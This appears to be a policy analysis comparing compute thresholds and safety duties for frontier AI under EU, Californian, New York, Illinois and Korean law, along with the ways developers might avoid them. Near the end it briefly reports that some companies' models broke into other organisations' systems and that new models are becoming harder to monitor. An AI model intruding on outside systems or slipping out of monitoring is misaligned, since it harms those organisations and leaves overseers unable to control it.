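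California's law applies to any person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) set no geographic limit, so on a literal reading they cover a company in Paris with no business in the state. Courts might reject that reach, because the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine lets them strike down state laws that burden trade between states too heavily. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's law may be safer from such a challenge because it has a territorial limit.

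A developer can't benefit from that limit just by moving its chips. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), deploying a model means making it available to others, so a model trained in Ohio is covered if its developer offers it to New Yorkers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

South Korea's law applies to foreign systems that affect users or markets in the country, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Larger foreign companies without a Korean office must also appoint a local representative. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* lists the draft decree's thresholds for this requirement as total revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. Smaller foreign companies don't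 need a representative, but the law still applies to them.

| Law | What connects a developer to it | Does moving the training run help? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Making the model available in the EU | No |
| California SB 53 | Training a frontier model; no stated place | Doubtful, especially for a company with staff or customers there |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating the model partly in New York | Only if the developer also keeps the model out of New York |
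| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Affecting Korean users or markets | No |

Moving can therefore help mainly with models that a company keeps for internal use, and New York is the clearest case.

Some companies have predicted that developers will relocate anyway. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that New York's original bill would force many open-model projects to close or leave the state. CCIA named no project that had left. According to JD Supra, the original bill had the same territorial clause, so leaving would have achieved little.

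Lawmakers may still soften a law because they fear losing companies. New York's original bill had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the final law cut both to a tenth. But the amendments also brought the law into line with California's, which explains the lower penalties at least as well as a fear of relocation does. Illinois then took a stricter approach by requiring audits, which is hard to explain as part of a simple race to attract developers.

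### What complying costs

Published estimates of compliance costs are old and vary widely. The lowest come from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), which put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time, and its estimates were based on the European Parliament's draft, which differs from the final Act.

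The highest figure is 17%, which *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. *Red Teaming AI Policy* repeats it, along with a maximum of €400,000. But the 2021 study is a poor guide to what a frontier developer pays, because it concerned AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and predates the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

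The table compares these estimates with the cost of a training run, using Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Those figures are low, since the European Commission put the cost of a 10^25 run at "tens of millions of Euros" the same year. The last row is an assumed case of a company employing ten people on compliance for a year at $300,000 each.

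| Compliance cost | 10^25 run, $7 million | 10^26 run, $70 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | $5,000 | $49,000 |
| 1.34% | $94,000 | $940,000 |
| 17% | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| Ten staff | $3 million (43%) | $3 million (4%) |

The first two rows are somewhat too low, because The Future Society's percentages apply to total investment and the table applies them to chip rental alone. The last row seems the most realistic, since people have to do most of the work and the amount of work doesn't grow with the model. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or setting up an incident process costs about as much at 10^25 as at 10^26. If so, the incentive to avoid the rules, relative to the cost of the run, is about ten times stronger at the EU's threshold than at 10^26.

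The possible fine matters more to a small company than the paperwork. Every company with a turnover below €500 million faces the same EU maximum of €15 million, which is nine months' revenue for a start-up with annual revenue of €20 million. The Commission has promised particular consideration for companies releasing their first systemic-risk model, which should reduce their risk in practice.

Crossing the 10^25 threshold also adds more obligations for developers of free and open-source models than for other developers. Below it, the EU exempts these developers from keeping technical documentation, supplying information to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative. The exemptions end once a model is in the systemic-risk class. Models whose licences require very large users to negotiate separate terms do not qualify for the exemptions, even below the threshold.

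Crossing 10^26 adds much less compliance work for a company that already complies in Europe. Freshfields' *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025) finds that California's law and the EU's overlap in transparency, governance and incident reporting, and that a company can reuse much of its safety framework. A developer with European customers therefore has more reason to stay below 10^25 than below 10^26, while a developer without European customers has no threshold duties until 10^26.

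### Training just below a threshold

No law in force forbids a developer to stop at 9.9×10^24 FLOP. The cost is a weaker model. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, the pace cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a developer that cuts a planned run to fit under a threshold gives up about

months of progress = 9 × log2(planned compute ÷ threshold)

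| Planned compute, as a multiple of the threshold | Progress given up |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.4 months |
| 1.5 | 5 months |
| 2 | 9 months |
| 3 | 14 months |
| 10 | 30 months |

A small company that planned to train with 1.2×10^25 FLOP might accept a model two months behind to save $3 million and avoid the risk of a fine. Few would accept falling more than a year behind. Any developers that hold back should mostly be those whose plans were slightly over the threshold.

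Stopping below the threshold also limits what the developer can do later, because the EU counts a provider's further training of its own model. A company that stops at 9×10^24 FLOP can add only 10^24 more before it reaches the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk, but the duties then start only when it informs the provider of its decision, so the developer has at least gained some time.

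In California, a company gains less from the differences once it has crossed 10^26 training operations, because it remains a frontier developer whatever it trains next.

Companies in other fields respond to size limits. A 2016 study by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusually large number of French firms with just under 50 employees, the size at which many additional labour rules applied. But a French firm can stay at 49 employees for years, while a leading AI developer passes quickly through the equivalent range. If its compute grows fivefold a year, it goes from 80% of a threshold to 100% in about seven weeks. A developer whose compute grows only because chips get cheaper, at 49% a year, takes nearly seven months. Mid-sized developers are therefore more likely than the leaders to cluster just below a threshold.

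Public data can't show whether models cluster this way, because Epoch AI's estimates are too rough to tell a model at 9×10^24 from one at 1.1×10^25. Notices to the Commission wouldn't reveal a cluster either, because providers don't have to send one for a model below the threshold.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A shortage of chips and more efficient training explain this better than clustering does. McCandlish said that some of the models were far below 10^26, whereas a company trying to use its full allowance would stay close to it. Anthropic has also asked for a US threshold of 10^25, which would cover any of these models above that number.

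### Choosing a favourable count

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, so developers have some legitimate choice of method. Under the EU's 30% margin, a provider could in good faith report 9.9×10^24 for a model whose true total was almost 1.3×10^25. By the formula above, that difference equals a little over three months of progress. A provider that picks a method because it expects the answer to be too low is no longer using its best judgement, and has moved from avoidance to evasion.

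A developer can also plan its training around the computing that the EU does not count toward a model's total. It might use publicly accessible synthetic data, though its competitors can then train on the same data. Or it might train a large model, keep it in-house and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. In the EU, the large model's training may not count toward the small one's total. This second approach works less well in California, where training the large model makes the company a frontier developer even if it never sells that model. The company would avoid only the release report for the small model.

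### Using a smaller company

A large company cannot avoid the $500 million revenue test in California and New York by putting its research in a subsidiary with no revenue, because both laws count the revenue of affiliates, however many intermediate companies there are between them.

An investor without control is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count. A start-up could take billions from a technology company and still have only the lighter duties, provided that its own revenue stayed low. Neither statute sets a percentage at which a stake becomes control, so it is arguable whether an investor that owns 40% and also supplies all the chips has control. The drawback is that the investor has to give up control of the start-up.

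Developers can also benefit from a gap without planning to, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer whose 2027 revenue passes $500 million in March has only the lighter duties until January 2028.

Two companies might instead divide one training run, so that neither uses enough compute to be a frontier developer. New York's law defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that planned the run together would probably count as one developer. California's definitions lack that phrase, which makes it easier for a shared model to end up with no responsible developer. The EU has no revenue test to avoid. A company that commissions a model from another firm and releases it under its own name is the provider. In a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider.

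### Withholding or delaying a release

A developer can lawfully keep a model out of Europe. If the model was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the developer then has no threshold duties in any of the jurisdictions compared here.

A large company can lose more in sales by withholding a model from the EU than it saves on compliance. Suppose the company with $20 billion in revenue from the reporting example makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, and a new model would raise those sales by a tenth. Withholding the model would cost $400 million a year, or $1.1 million a day, so the assumed $3 million for compliance staff equals less than three days of lost sales. A start-up with no European customers loses nothing at first, but it may later want to sell there.

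Delay might also postpone the notice that the EU normally requires before training. Article 2 excludes research and development on a model before its release, so a developer that had not decided whether to sell in Europe could argue that it was not yet a provider and owed no notice. The argument is much weaker for a company that already sells other models there, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

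Companies have withheld AI products from Europe, but the best-known cases were about other laws. Apple held back its AI features in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms. In July that year Meta, then in a dispute with European regulators over training on users' posts, said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Yet in the same month it released its largest text model in Europe despite the EU threshold, having used about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train it. This is only weak evidence that the threshold does not deter releases, because the duties were still a year away.

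A developer could also have gained by releasing a model before 2 August 2025, because the EU gave existing models two more years to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late. It may have seen little value in the extra time, since the Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

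## What are the reasons for keeping national thresholds different?

Governments can defend different compute thresholds because they attach different duties to them, have different numbers of staff and face different risks. Nobody knows the right threshold, so a shared one could be wrong everywhere. These are fair reasons for some difference in thresholds, but much weaker reasons for counting compute differently or using different report forms, which probably create more extra work for developers than different thresholds do.

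### Different duties

A low threshold does less harm when the duty is light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) discusses rules that only require developers to register large models with the government. If the threshold is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but the government learns much more about who is training which models. A rule that restricts how a developer may release a model needs a careful cost-benefit analysis, because a mistake can keep a useful product off the market. A government that mainly wants information from developers can therefore reasonably choose a lower threshold than a government that imposes heavy duties.

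Existing laws do the opposite. The EU has a lower threshold than California but imposes heavier duties. The EU's defenders could reply that a provider can contest the presumption, and that the EU wants to prevent more kinds of harm. CSIS finds that the American state laws concentrate on catastrophes, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A model could cause these additional harms without being among the most capable. But they probably depend more on how many people use a model than on its training compute, and the EU already has a separate criterion for the number of users.

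This is also a better reason for having several thresholds than for having thresholds that differ by country. For instance, governments could all require a notice at 10^25 and an audit at 10^26.

### Different numbers of staff

A lower threshold gives a regulator more companies to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that the growing number of models could strain governments' ability to enforce their rules. Heim and Koessler add that a threshold below the frontier makes it burdensome for regulators to verify what companies report. A small agency might therefore need a higher threshold than a large one.

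Staffing doesn't explain the current numbers, though. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU unit that would examine frontier models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, or three for each of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. If the number of models above 10^25 reaches 103 by the end of 2028, the low end of the forecast, the same unit would have about one person for every three models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

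A shortage of staff is a weak reason for a high threshold, because a small agency can take notices from every developer above 10^25 FLOP and inspect only the models that worry it. It could also rely on another regulator's tests, which is easier if both regulators cover the same models.

### National industry, risk and sovereignty

Countries stand to gain and lose different amounts from AI. France and Germany want a higher EU threshold to help local firms, and Sacks opposes a lower American one partly to spare smaller companies. Writing about banking regulation in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, Romano (2019) argues that countries' banks and legal systems differ too much for one rule to suit them all. She cites a study of 83 countries between 1960 and 2000, which found that among countries with weak institutions, those that had financial crises grew faster on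 average than those that stayed stable. A poorer country might similarly accept more risk from AI in return for faster growth.

A country can reasonably set its own threshold for risks that stay within its borders. But a model that helps someone attack computer networks can do damage anywhere, so other countries also bear the risk.

Governments can also use local conditions as an excuse to protect local firms. Romano describes this in the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. The definition of capital included assets that mattered to particular countries' banks: deferred tax assets for Japan, rights to service mortgages for the United States, and minority stakes in other financial institutions for France and Germany. This happened within a shared rule, so agreeing on one compute threshold would not remove the problem.

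The argument from sovereignty is that a government answers to the people who live under its laws, and should be able to change those laws without foreign permission. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) calls harmonising AI rules "often a pipe dream" because countries are too varied and too protective of their own rule-making. It proposes reducing the burden on companies that face several sets of rules instead. The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, as the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged in a speech that Uuk describes.

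A government can keep its sovereignty and still choose the same number as others. New York and Illinois adopted California's 10^26, and each legislature can still change its own law. Thresholds can also differ under a shared law. Heim and Koessler point out that the EU's data-protection law requires impact assessments for "large scale" processing of personal data but leaves the threshold to member states, which have chosen different numbers.

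### One number could be wrong everywhere

Romano mainly argues that when every country adopts the same rule, they all suffer from its mistakes at once. Her example is the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Accords require banks to hold capital that can absorb losses, and more of it for riskier assets. Before the crisis, a bank needed $80 of capital for a $1,000 business loan, $40 for a $1,000 mortgage and only $16 for $1,000 of highly rated mortgage-backed securities, which are shares in a pool of mortgages. With $40 of capital, a bank could hold either one $1,000 mortgage or $2,500 of these securities.

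Banks in many countries bought the securities, and when American borrowers began to default, the losses spread around the world. Romano notes that banks held more of these securities on average than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which did not have to follow Basel. She adds that the rules were hard to update because any revision needed consensus among many countries. Slow revision would matter even more in AI. If the compute of leading training runs grew fivefold a year, it would increase 125-fold during a three-year negotiation.

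One danger of a shared threshold is that models below it would have no duties triggered by a compute threshold in any jurisdiction. A shared threshold of 10^26 operations would have left most of the 2026 Claude models in that position.

However, the comparison with banks is loose. The Basel rules encouraged banks to buy the same assets, whereas a compute threshold gives large developers little reason to build the same kind of model. Romano accepts that a shared rule is less dangerous when it does not influence firms' strategies.

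Different thresholds also do little to prevent regulators from missing a dangerous model. A shared threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover almost every model that the two thresholds cover now, since almost any model above 10^26 is also above 10^25. A dangerous model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be below both, and only another kind of test would catch it. Different thresholds do help if 10^25 is too low, because developers that stay out of Europe avoid unnecessary duties.

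### Would different numbers show which is right?

No government has shown that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, so using both thresholds might produce useful evidence. CSIS describes American states as test beds for AI policy. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the test of the state's law will be how valuable the information it produces is.

Governments can only learn from each other's experiments if they share the results. Wiseman (2014) argues in *Regulatory Islands* that American states often lack basic information about each other's rules in technical fields, which makes them "laboratories on islands". Companies then pay to comply with different rules, but other states learn little. Dorf and Sabel (1998) propose in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* that regional and national bodies require local experimenters to share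 what they learn.

The EU and California disagree about whether to cover models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. They would need the following information to find out whether the EU is right to do so.

| What to measure | What the EU collects | What California collects |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are in this range, counted the same way | Compute totals in providers' notices, but no published list | No compute totals |
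| How often these models cause harm or nearly do | Confidential reports of serious incidents, but not near misses | Nothing, since reports concern frontier models |
| Whether required tests found dangers that developers would have missed | Model reports from signatories of the Code, mostly private | Nothing on these models |
| What the duties cost developers | No regular figures | No regular figures |
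| What developers changed because of the duties | Apparently nothing systematic | Apparently nothing systematic |

The AI Office may be starting to fill some of these gaps. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the Office has to protect trade secrets, and no arrangement appears to give California access to the answers.

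Even with better data, the effects of the two thresholds would be hard to compare because companies sell the same models in the EU and California. If a developer assesses a 3×10^25 model because EU law requires it, Californians benefit too. Researchers would need similar models that are not subject to the EU requirement, and there may be few of them.

Serious incidents may also be too rare for researchers to measure the effect of different rules. Suppose the EU's duties cut a model's chance of causing one from 4% to 2% a year. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,100 model-years of data in each group, with and without the duties, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 70 models in each group, that would take 16 years. Researchers would probably get an answer sooner from near misses and test results, which are more common.

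The experiments aren't very independent either, since many of the same people worked on them. CSIS notes that Bengio supported California's vetoed bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, vice-chaired another group. California, New York and Illinois can't learn from each other about the right compute threshold because all three use 10^26, but they could learn about audits, which only Illinois requires.

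The case for keeping thresholds different as an experiment is weak for now. The EU and California could strengthen that case without adopting the same threshold. Romano notes that securities regulators cooperate across borders through memoranda of understanding even though their rules differ. A similar agreement could let the AI Office and California exchange compute totals and anonymised test results.

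### The costs of difference

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that conflicting AI rules raise compliance costs, make it harder to hold companies accountable and deepen geopolitical divisions. Different thresholds alone add little to compliance costs, since a developer can calculate one total and compare it with each threshold. Most of the duplicate work comes from different forms, deadlines and counting rules.

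Secrecy about training compute causes more confusion about which models a law covers than differences between national thresholds do. CSIS, using Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-4.5 among three models above 10^26 as of May 2026, although Epoch AI's low-precision estimate puts it below. A single threshold of 10^26 would therefore not settle whether a law covers GPT-4.5.

Governments may also loosen their rules to compete for companies. CSIS finds that American state bills tend to lose their most disputed provisions and grow more alike as they move through the legislature. New York dropped a ban on releasing high-risk models, and California dropped a requirement for outside evaluation, although Illinois's audit duty is an exception to the trend. New York and California both kept the 10^26 threshold, so a shared number would not have prevented this loosening. A shared set of duties could also be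 weak. CSIS describes the measures common to most frameworks as the minimum that the parties could agree on.

### Different numbers and different definitions

Governments can set different thresholds to suit their staff, industry or tolerance for risk while using the same definition of compute. If their definitions differ, even identical thresholds will cover different models. Using the thresholds as an experiment therefore requires a common definition, so that governments can compare their results.

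In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", which would match the American order and make it easier for regulators to cooperate. Agreeing on which stages of computing to count is harder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a disagreement over whether to include only pre-training or also later training and the computing used to run a model. A shared definition could also be wrong in every jurisdiction that adopts it, for instance by leaving out the computing used to run a model.

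Developers could solve much of this by reporting each stage separately. In the earlier example of a model trained partly on private synthetic data, the EU could calculate its total of 1.2×10^25 and California its possible 9×10^24 from the same form. If either government later decided it had counted the wrong stages, it could recalculate the totals of older models.

| Difference | Good reason to keep it? |
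|---|---|
| Threshold number | Yes, if duties, staff or tolerance for risk differ |
| Stages of computing counted | Some, while experts disagree, but developers could report each stage separately |
| Floating-point operations only, or integer operations too | No |
| Method of estimating and margin of error | No |
| Harms that count as an incident | Yes, where governments disagree about what to protect |
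| Deadline for the same kind of incident | Weak |
| How long developers must keep documents | Weak |
| Layout of the report | No |

The EU's choice to count violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents is a political judgement, and American states may reasonably disagree. They could still use the same reporting form as the EU for the date, the model and a description of what happened. The form could also list possible harms, and each government could state which ones a developer must report.

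## Has EU law already become the common standard?

A common rule could emerge without any agreement between governments if companies followed EU law everywhere or other lawmakers copied it. Some of this has happened. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety documents that apply to a model wherever its users live and cover a risk that is in the EU's rules but not in California's law. But no government outside the EU appears to have adopted the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and many of the duties that EU and American laws share began as company practice.

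### How EU rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules shape markets outside the EU. A company that must meet an EU rule to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to meet the rule everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product. Bradford argued that this happens when five conditions hold:

- the EU market is too valuable to give up
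- the EU has the staff and expertise to enforce the rule
- the rule is stricter than those elsewhere
- the rule applies to something that can't move abroad, such as sales to European consumers
- companies can't easily make a separate version for Europe

A foreign government can also copy an EU rule into its own law. It needs only a wish to regulate and a text to copy, but pressure from companies helps. A company that already follows the EU rule worldwide loses little if its own government adopts it, and its domestic rivals then have to pay to comply too.

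Frontier AI meets only some of Bradford's conditions. Europe is a large market, and a developer can't escape the AI Act by moving its data centre. The EU's capacity to enforce the Act is more doubtful, since the unit that examines frontier models had 36 staff when its powers began. The EU is also not the strictest regulator on every point. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit, while CSIS notes that the text of the AI Act does not require outside evaluation. A company that followed only EU law would then not meet Illinois's requirements.

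A company can treat Europe separately for some duties but not others. A developer has to test only once whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because the answer is the same in every country. But it can report to the EU's AI Office alone at no extra cost. If Bradford is right, testing, but not reporting, should spread beyond Europe.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect to AI in 2022, before the Act had a compute threshold. They thought companies were most likely to follow EU rules worldwide for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can check that forecast yet.

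### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns models in the systemic-risk class. The table shows companies' positions on the Code in September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page the Commission keeps up to date.

| Position | Companies |
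|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list, though Epoch AI credits them with a model at or above 10^25 | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu, Aramco |

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies at the start, and the list now has 21. All the large companies it named are still on the list, so those that left were probably small. Most of the 21 are not known to have a model near 10^25, so the safety chapter imposes no obligations on them. The signatures that matter for the threshold are those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the company with the largest known training run.

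Signatories to the EU code of practice can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta cited legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

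The Code still affects Meta, which refused to sign it. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way. In practice, the Code is therefore the benchmark for every provider in Europe. A signature does not show how a company behaves outside Europe, and the companies' own documents are better evidence of that.

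### One document or two?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both the company's safety framework under California's law and the public summary of the longer, private framework it wrote for the EU. The AI Office is entitled to the full text of the EU framework.

The public document combines the two sets of rules in several ways:

- It covers any model that is either a frontier model in California or a systemic-risk model in the EU.
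- Its headings follow the Code's commitments closely, from "systemic risk identification" to "systemic risk acceptance determination".
- Its definition of severe harm includes California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- Its section on loss of control adds California's list of crimes that a model might commit by itself (murder, assault, extortion and theft).

The policy's scope matters most for models that fall between the EU and California thresholds. If OpenAI sold a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP in both the EU and California, California's law would not treat it as a frontier model. OpenAI's policy would still cover it, because EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk. OpenAI would have to assess the model and limit its risks before release, and Californians would benefit from that work. In this limited sense, the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold already applies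 in the United States, but only because of how one company worded its policy.

OpenAI limits some other duties to one jurisdiction. It promises to update a model's safety report when the facts change, but only for models under the EU Act, and it promises a repair plan only for breaches of the Code. An American company is responsible for compliance in California and an Irish one for compliance in the EU. This matches the prediction from Bradford's conditions, since a company can easily confine a report or a repair plan to one place.

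OpenAI's public document leaves out one of the Code's more demanding commitments. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), signatories must have independent outside evaluators test each new frontier model unless it is similar to one already considered safe. OpenAI's document says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts, though the private version could be firmer.

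Anthropic and Google have no separate public framework for Europe either.

| Company | Voluntary policy | Framework for legal duties | Does the legal framework cover harmful manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, but with no risk levels yet |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework | Not when first published; yes by July 2026 |
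| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Apparently the same document | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two public documents, one for what the law requires and one for what the company chooses to do. Neither company has separate documents for Europe and the United States.

### Did the EU cause the change?

Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run an influence campaign during an election, is a good test of the EU's influence because the Code requires signatories to assess it and California's law does not. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), which introduced its legal framework, listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By 23 July 2026, ten days before the Commission could start fining providers, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to the framework, though its voluntary policy still sets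 no threshold for that risk. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its own voluntary framework tracks, but a year later its legal framework included manipulation. EU law is the most likely reason that both legal frameworks now cover it.

The effect may be limited. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, relies mainly on monitoring after release, and has no levels at which it must act.

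The influence of EU law is less clear in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework defines a frontier model as one with "significant generality" and "high-impact capabilities", phrases that also appear in the AI Act. This wording is the main sign of influence, because its sections on scope and governance mention neither the Act nor California's law.

Most of the rest predates both laws. Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, twelve had done so. Five of them (Magic, Naver, Meta, G42 and Nvidia) are not on the Commission's list of signatories, so the Code can't explain why they published.

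*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month as the final Code, compared companies' existing practices with the Code's safety chapter. According to CSIS, it found a great deal of alignment. The Code and company practices probably influenced each other, because the drafters took feedback from providers over several rounds. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* similarly says that signing reinforces measures the company already had. The dates support this claim, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting itself as a pioneer. Following the Code worldwide took little extra effort for the leading developers, partly because the Code describes much of what they were already doing.

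California's law is probably also why Europeans can read Anthropic's legal framework. Anthropic published it on 19 December 2025, more than four months after the EU's duties began but only 13 days before California's did. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, while under the EU's Code the public may get only a summary.

### What other governments copied

Much of the common material in these laws has a traceable origin, though similar wording can't prove that one lawmaker copied another.

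| Element | Earliest source among these texts | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 | US executive order, October 2023 | California, New York, Illinois, South Korea |
| Threshold of 10^25 | EU AI Act | EU; Anthropic's proposal for a US federal law |
| Safety framework | Companies' voluntary policies, from September 2023 | EU Code, California, New York, Illinois |
| Duty to report serious incidents | EU AI Act | EU, California, New York, Illinois |
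| Revenue test of $500 million | California's law of 2025 | California, New York, Illinois |
| Duty to assess harmful manipulation | EU Code | EU; the three companies' frameworks |

California took its compute threshold from the revoked executive order and its approach from its own experts. The California Assembly analysis describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. That earlier bill would already have required a safety protocol and incident reports in 2024, before the Code was written. California's lawmakers therefore did not need the Code as a model, though the AI Act was finished by then and may have influenced them.

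The governor's amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, before the EU finished its Code, already required a safety protocol. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the amendments then replaced New York's test of company size with California's revenue test, replaced its concept of "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", and added a report at release. The Forum explains that the earlier differences had raised concerns about a patchwork of rules for companies operating across the country. Those concerns gave New York a reason to match California, but not the EU.

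Illinois's law and the Massachusetts bill then repeated California's two figures. American lawmakers have carried the 10^26 figure from one text to the next for three years, even though the order that introduced it lasted only 15 months.

South Korea combined the EU and American approaches. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after the EU Act had entered into force and while Biden's order was still in effect. Like EU law, the Korean law applies to foreign companies and sets separate duties for AI in sensitive fields such as health care. The government later set the compute threshold by decree at the American figure of 10^26 operations.

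CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains the similarities between EU and American rules. It points out that the first internationally influential text on frontier AI was Biden's order, not an EU law. In its view the rules evolved together between 2023 and 2025 because the same companies, academics and civil society groups took part everywhere. Some of those groups had the same philanthropic funders, and state lawmakers coordinated with one another.

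This account fits the dates better than the idea that the EU simply exported its rules. However, people who took part in both processes could also have carried EU ideas to California, so the overlap does not show how much each side contributed. The Brussels effect also explains better than parallel evolution why company documents have come to include harmful manipulation as a risk, since no American state has asked for it.

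### Has California's law spread abroad?

The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect" in the 1990s, after the state's strict rules on car emissions spread to other states and to manufacturers. California's AI law has had the same effect on New York and Illinois, whose laws it inspired, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* by Singer and colleagues. They expect governments elsewhere to face similar questions about which companies to cover and how to handle incident reports. No foreign law modelled on California's appears to exist yet.

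California's law has so far had influence abroad through companies' documents. OpenAI's public summary for the EU uses California's figure of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in its definition of severe harm, although the EU has no such minimum. The definition is not limited to harms on that scale, so it need not conflict with EU law. But a company that built its assessments around the figure could pay less attention to smaller harms that EU law also covers, such as violations of fundamental rights.

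Combining the documents may also widen what California can enforce, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, and OpenAI's framework includes promises on manipulation. The attorney general could argue that the state can enforce those promises, and OpenAI could reply that the state's law concerns only frameworks for catastrophic risk.

### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

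Mätzler describes the Commission's approach as very cooperative before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, asking providers of systemic-risk models additional questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for reports from companies that build on others' models.

The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers are not public. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or ordered a model off the market.

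The visible changes in company practice came before enforcement began. Google updated its framework in April, OpenAI published its joint framework in May, and Anthropic had added manipulation to its own by July. On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) announced that the company had strengthened its practices in line with the EU framework. Companies that expect enforcement would behave this way, but they would also have been preparing for New York's and Illinois's laws, which take effect in January 2027.

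It is harder to find any change since August that the Commission caused. OpenAI and Anthropic had their own strong reasons to tighten security after their models broke into other organisations' systems, so even a clear improvement in the autumn would be hard to attribute to the Commission.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to go beyond requesting information and to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also asked for the means to verify providers' claims about their compute and test results, because the heaviest duties depend on providers' own declarations.

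### Why the duties converged and the numbers did not
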